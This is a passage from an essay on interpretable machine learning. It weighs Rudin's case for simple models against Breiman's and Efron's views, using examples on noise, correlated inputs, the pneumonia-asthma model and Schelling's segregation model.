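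Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why so many datasets pass this test. If the outcome is noisy, complex models overfit, and an analyst who checks them on new cases will switch to a simpler kind of model. Among simpler kinds, a larger share of models is near-optimal. Across 19 datasets, this share fell as the researchers allowed deeper decision trees or more inputs in linear models. When they deliberately mislabeled up to a quarter of the cases in 12 datasets, the number of near-optimal trees tended to rise.

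Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on experiments. The experiments also leave a gap, because a large share of simple models may be close to the best simple model even if the best complex model is much better. To rule that out, the analyst still has to compare the best simple model with the best complex one on new cases.

In a later essay, Rudin limits the claim to noisy outcomes, such as whether somebody will commit a crime. It does not cover recognizing objects in images, where neural networks are far ahead. Rudin also counts more models as simple than Breiman did. Breiman believed in an "Occam dilemma", a conflict between accuracy and simplicity, but was probably thinking of linear formulas and of trees that no program had fully optimized. Rudin includes optimized trees and additive models, which have a separate curve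 for each input.

Recent comparisons partly support Rudin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which is a type of additive model, on survey data. It scored 0.8430, while boosted trees, a neural network and a large pretrained network for tabular data scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. But the additive model's predictions correlated at only 0.83 with the pretrained network's, so models with nearly the same accuracy could disagree about individual people.

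In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the same type of additive model ranked ahead of XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on a collection of regression tasks. The paper still describes a gap between interpretable and black-box models. *TabTune* (2025) reports that pretrained networks are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. Whether that gain justifies using a model nobody can read depends on how much harm its errors would cause.

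Le and Clarke argue more generally that the most accurate models tend to be only partly interpretable. They prove that, with unlimited data, a suitably weighted average of interpretable models predicts at least as well as any one of them, but the average is not interpretable by their definition. They accept that a simple model may do better when the sample is small.

Dense relations set a firmer limit on Rudin's approach. If 100 uncorrelated inputs each have a coefficient of 0.08, R-squared is 0.64, and leaving out any one input lowers it by 0.08², or 0.0064. With a margin of 0.005, the Rashomon set contains infinitely many linear formulas, but every one of them must include all 100 inputs.

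Correlation among the inputs can make a short formula a good substitute for a long one, even though it makes individual coefficients harder to interpret. If 100 inputs have equal coefficients and all correlate with one another at 0.3, a formula with any ten of them keeps about 83 percent of the explained variance. If the inputs are uncorrelated, ten of them keep only 10 percent, but each coefficient stays the same whichever other inputs are in the formula.

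Noise alone does not guarantee that a short formula can replace a long one. The genetic score for height contains correlated variants and leaves more than half of the variance in height unexplained, yet no short list of variants can replace it.

Even where a short substitute exists, it does not show which inputs matter, because any ten of the 100 correlated inputs would work and the choice among them is arbitrary. The models Rudin counts as simple are also not always short. Hoadley's credit scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, but the scorecards Hoadley compared used at least 27 characteristics. An additive model of that size still has to divide credit for its predictions among correlated inputs, as a linear formula does.

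### Checking a formula without holding it in mind

A person who cannot keep 81 coefficients in mind can still learn a great deal about the formula by experimenting with it. A computer can list the cases where two near-duplicate inputs differ most, refit the formula to resampled data to see which coefficients change, or find the smallest change that would reverse a loan decision. For a linear formula, these calculations are quick and exact. A person can use each one to answer a single question without thinking about all the terms at once.

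People who know the subject can also check a formula one term at a time. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included accounting data on cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came from interpreting the results and then correcting the data, which also exposed false assumptions about how the records were produced. Rudin recalls that the power engineers could comment on the logistic regression formulas, and that their comments helped find the problems.

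The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues (2015) is the best-known case. It was an additive model with several dozen inputs, and in it asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death. Nobody had to understand all the inputs to find this alarming. It exposed a flaw in the planned use of the data, since asthmatic patients had died less often only because they received extra care, which they could have lost if the predictions had guided treatment. An earlier team had rejected a more accurate neural network trained on the same problem because it might have contained similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

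The case is strong evidence that a reader can learn something from a formula without holding all of it in mind. But it was an easy case, because doctors know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. With correlated inputs, surprising signs are common and often harmless. Pazzani and Bay found at least one sign reversal in each of their six datasets, so a doctor who investigated every surprising sign would often find nothing wrong.

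Comparing an input's sign in the formula with its sign on its own helps to explain a surprising sign. If the input is associated with lower risk both ways, as asthma was, the other inputs did not create the surprising sign, and the doctor should ask how the data came about. If the sign is surprising only in the formula, the input may be a suppressor, or the other inputs may have corrected for confounding.

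Dropping asthma from the inputs would not have solved the problem. By the omitted-variable formula, part of asthma's negative coefficient would have moved to any remaining inputs that tend to accompany it, such as wheezing. The predictions would still have been too low for many asthmatic patients, and the reason would have been harder to see.

Checking also finds only faults that someone thinks to look for. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the formula's coefficients were often worse at correcting its price for an apartment with three bathrooms than people who could not. A computer could have flagged that apartment immediately, but only if someone had asked it to search for unusual layouts.

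### Whether prediction should come before attribution

Breiman held that analysts should first find a model that predicts well and only then ask which inputs matter, because, as Rudin explains, importance calculated from an inaccurate model may not reflect the process that produced the data. Breiman complained of hundreds or even thousands of articles that treated an input as important because its coefficient was statistically significant, without checking whether a linear formula fit the data. Murdoch and colleagues agree that if a model predicts poorly, anything an analyst learns from it is unlikely to be accurate.

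The statistician Bradley Efron disagreed with Breiman's emphasis, arguing in a comment published with Breiman's 2001 paper that scientists should open black boxes and find out how they work. In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (2020), Efron adds that prediction is much easier than attribution, which means identifying the inputs that matter. A prediction algorithm can combine many weak associations, including some that will not last, but attribution needs strong evidence about individual inputs. In one of Efron's examples, a random forest used the activity of about 6,000 genes to distinguish men with prostate cancer from healthy men. It did about as well after Efron removed the genes it had relied on most.

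Breiman and Efron can both be right. Poor predictions are a good reason to distrust what a formula seems to show about its inputs, but a formula can predict well and still mislead us about them. Efron's warning matters more for dense formulas with correlated inputs, because their accuracy hardly depends on which inputs they contain.

Rudin would separate the two tasks entirely. To learn the effect of an input, Rudin prefers to match each case with others that are almost identical except for that input and compare their outcomes. This avoids relying on a formula's coefficients, but collinearity is still a problem, because when two inputs are near-duplicates, few cases differ much in one but hardly at all in the other.

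Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that what people can learn from a model is limited mainly by what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's complexity. Sullivan's example is the economist Thomas Schelling's very simple model of segregation, in which two kinds of coins on a checkerboard stand for two groups of people. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 percent of its neighbors are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated.

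This model is easy to understand, but on its own it shows only that mild preferences *could* produce segregation. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers also needed evidence that such preferences affect where people live, which they began to collect only years later. They did not need to know whether a particular version of the model ran on a computer or a checkerboard. Sullivan concludes that a model can provide understanding even if some of its workings are hidden, as long as good evidence links it to what it is meant to explain.

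This diagnosis fits linear formulas well. The St. Petersburg formula is fully visible, but its coefficients still do not show whether sulfur dioxide causes disease. Showing that requires evidence about how the pollutants and the disease are related, such as which other causes vary with them. Räz notes, however, that he and Claus Beisbart have challenged Sullivan's view that people already understand machine learning models well enough to learn about the world from them.

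The length of a formula also matters more than Sullivan's argument suggests, because it affects how much evidence a researcher needs. Schelling's model has one mechanism to test, while the height score has 12,111 variants, and for each one a geneticist would have to find out whether the variant itself affects height or only tends to be inherited with one that does.
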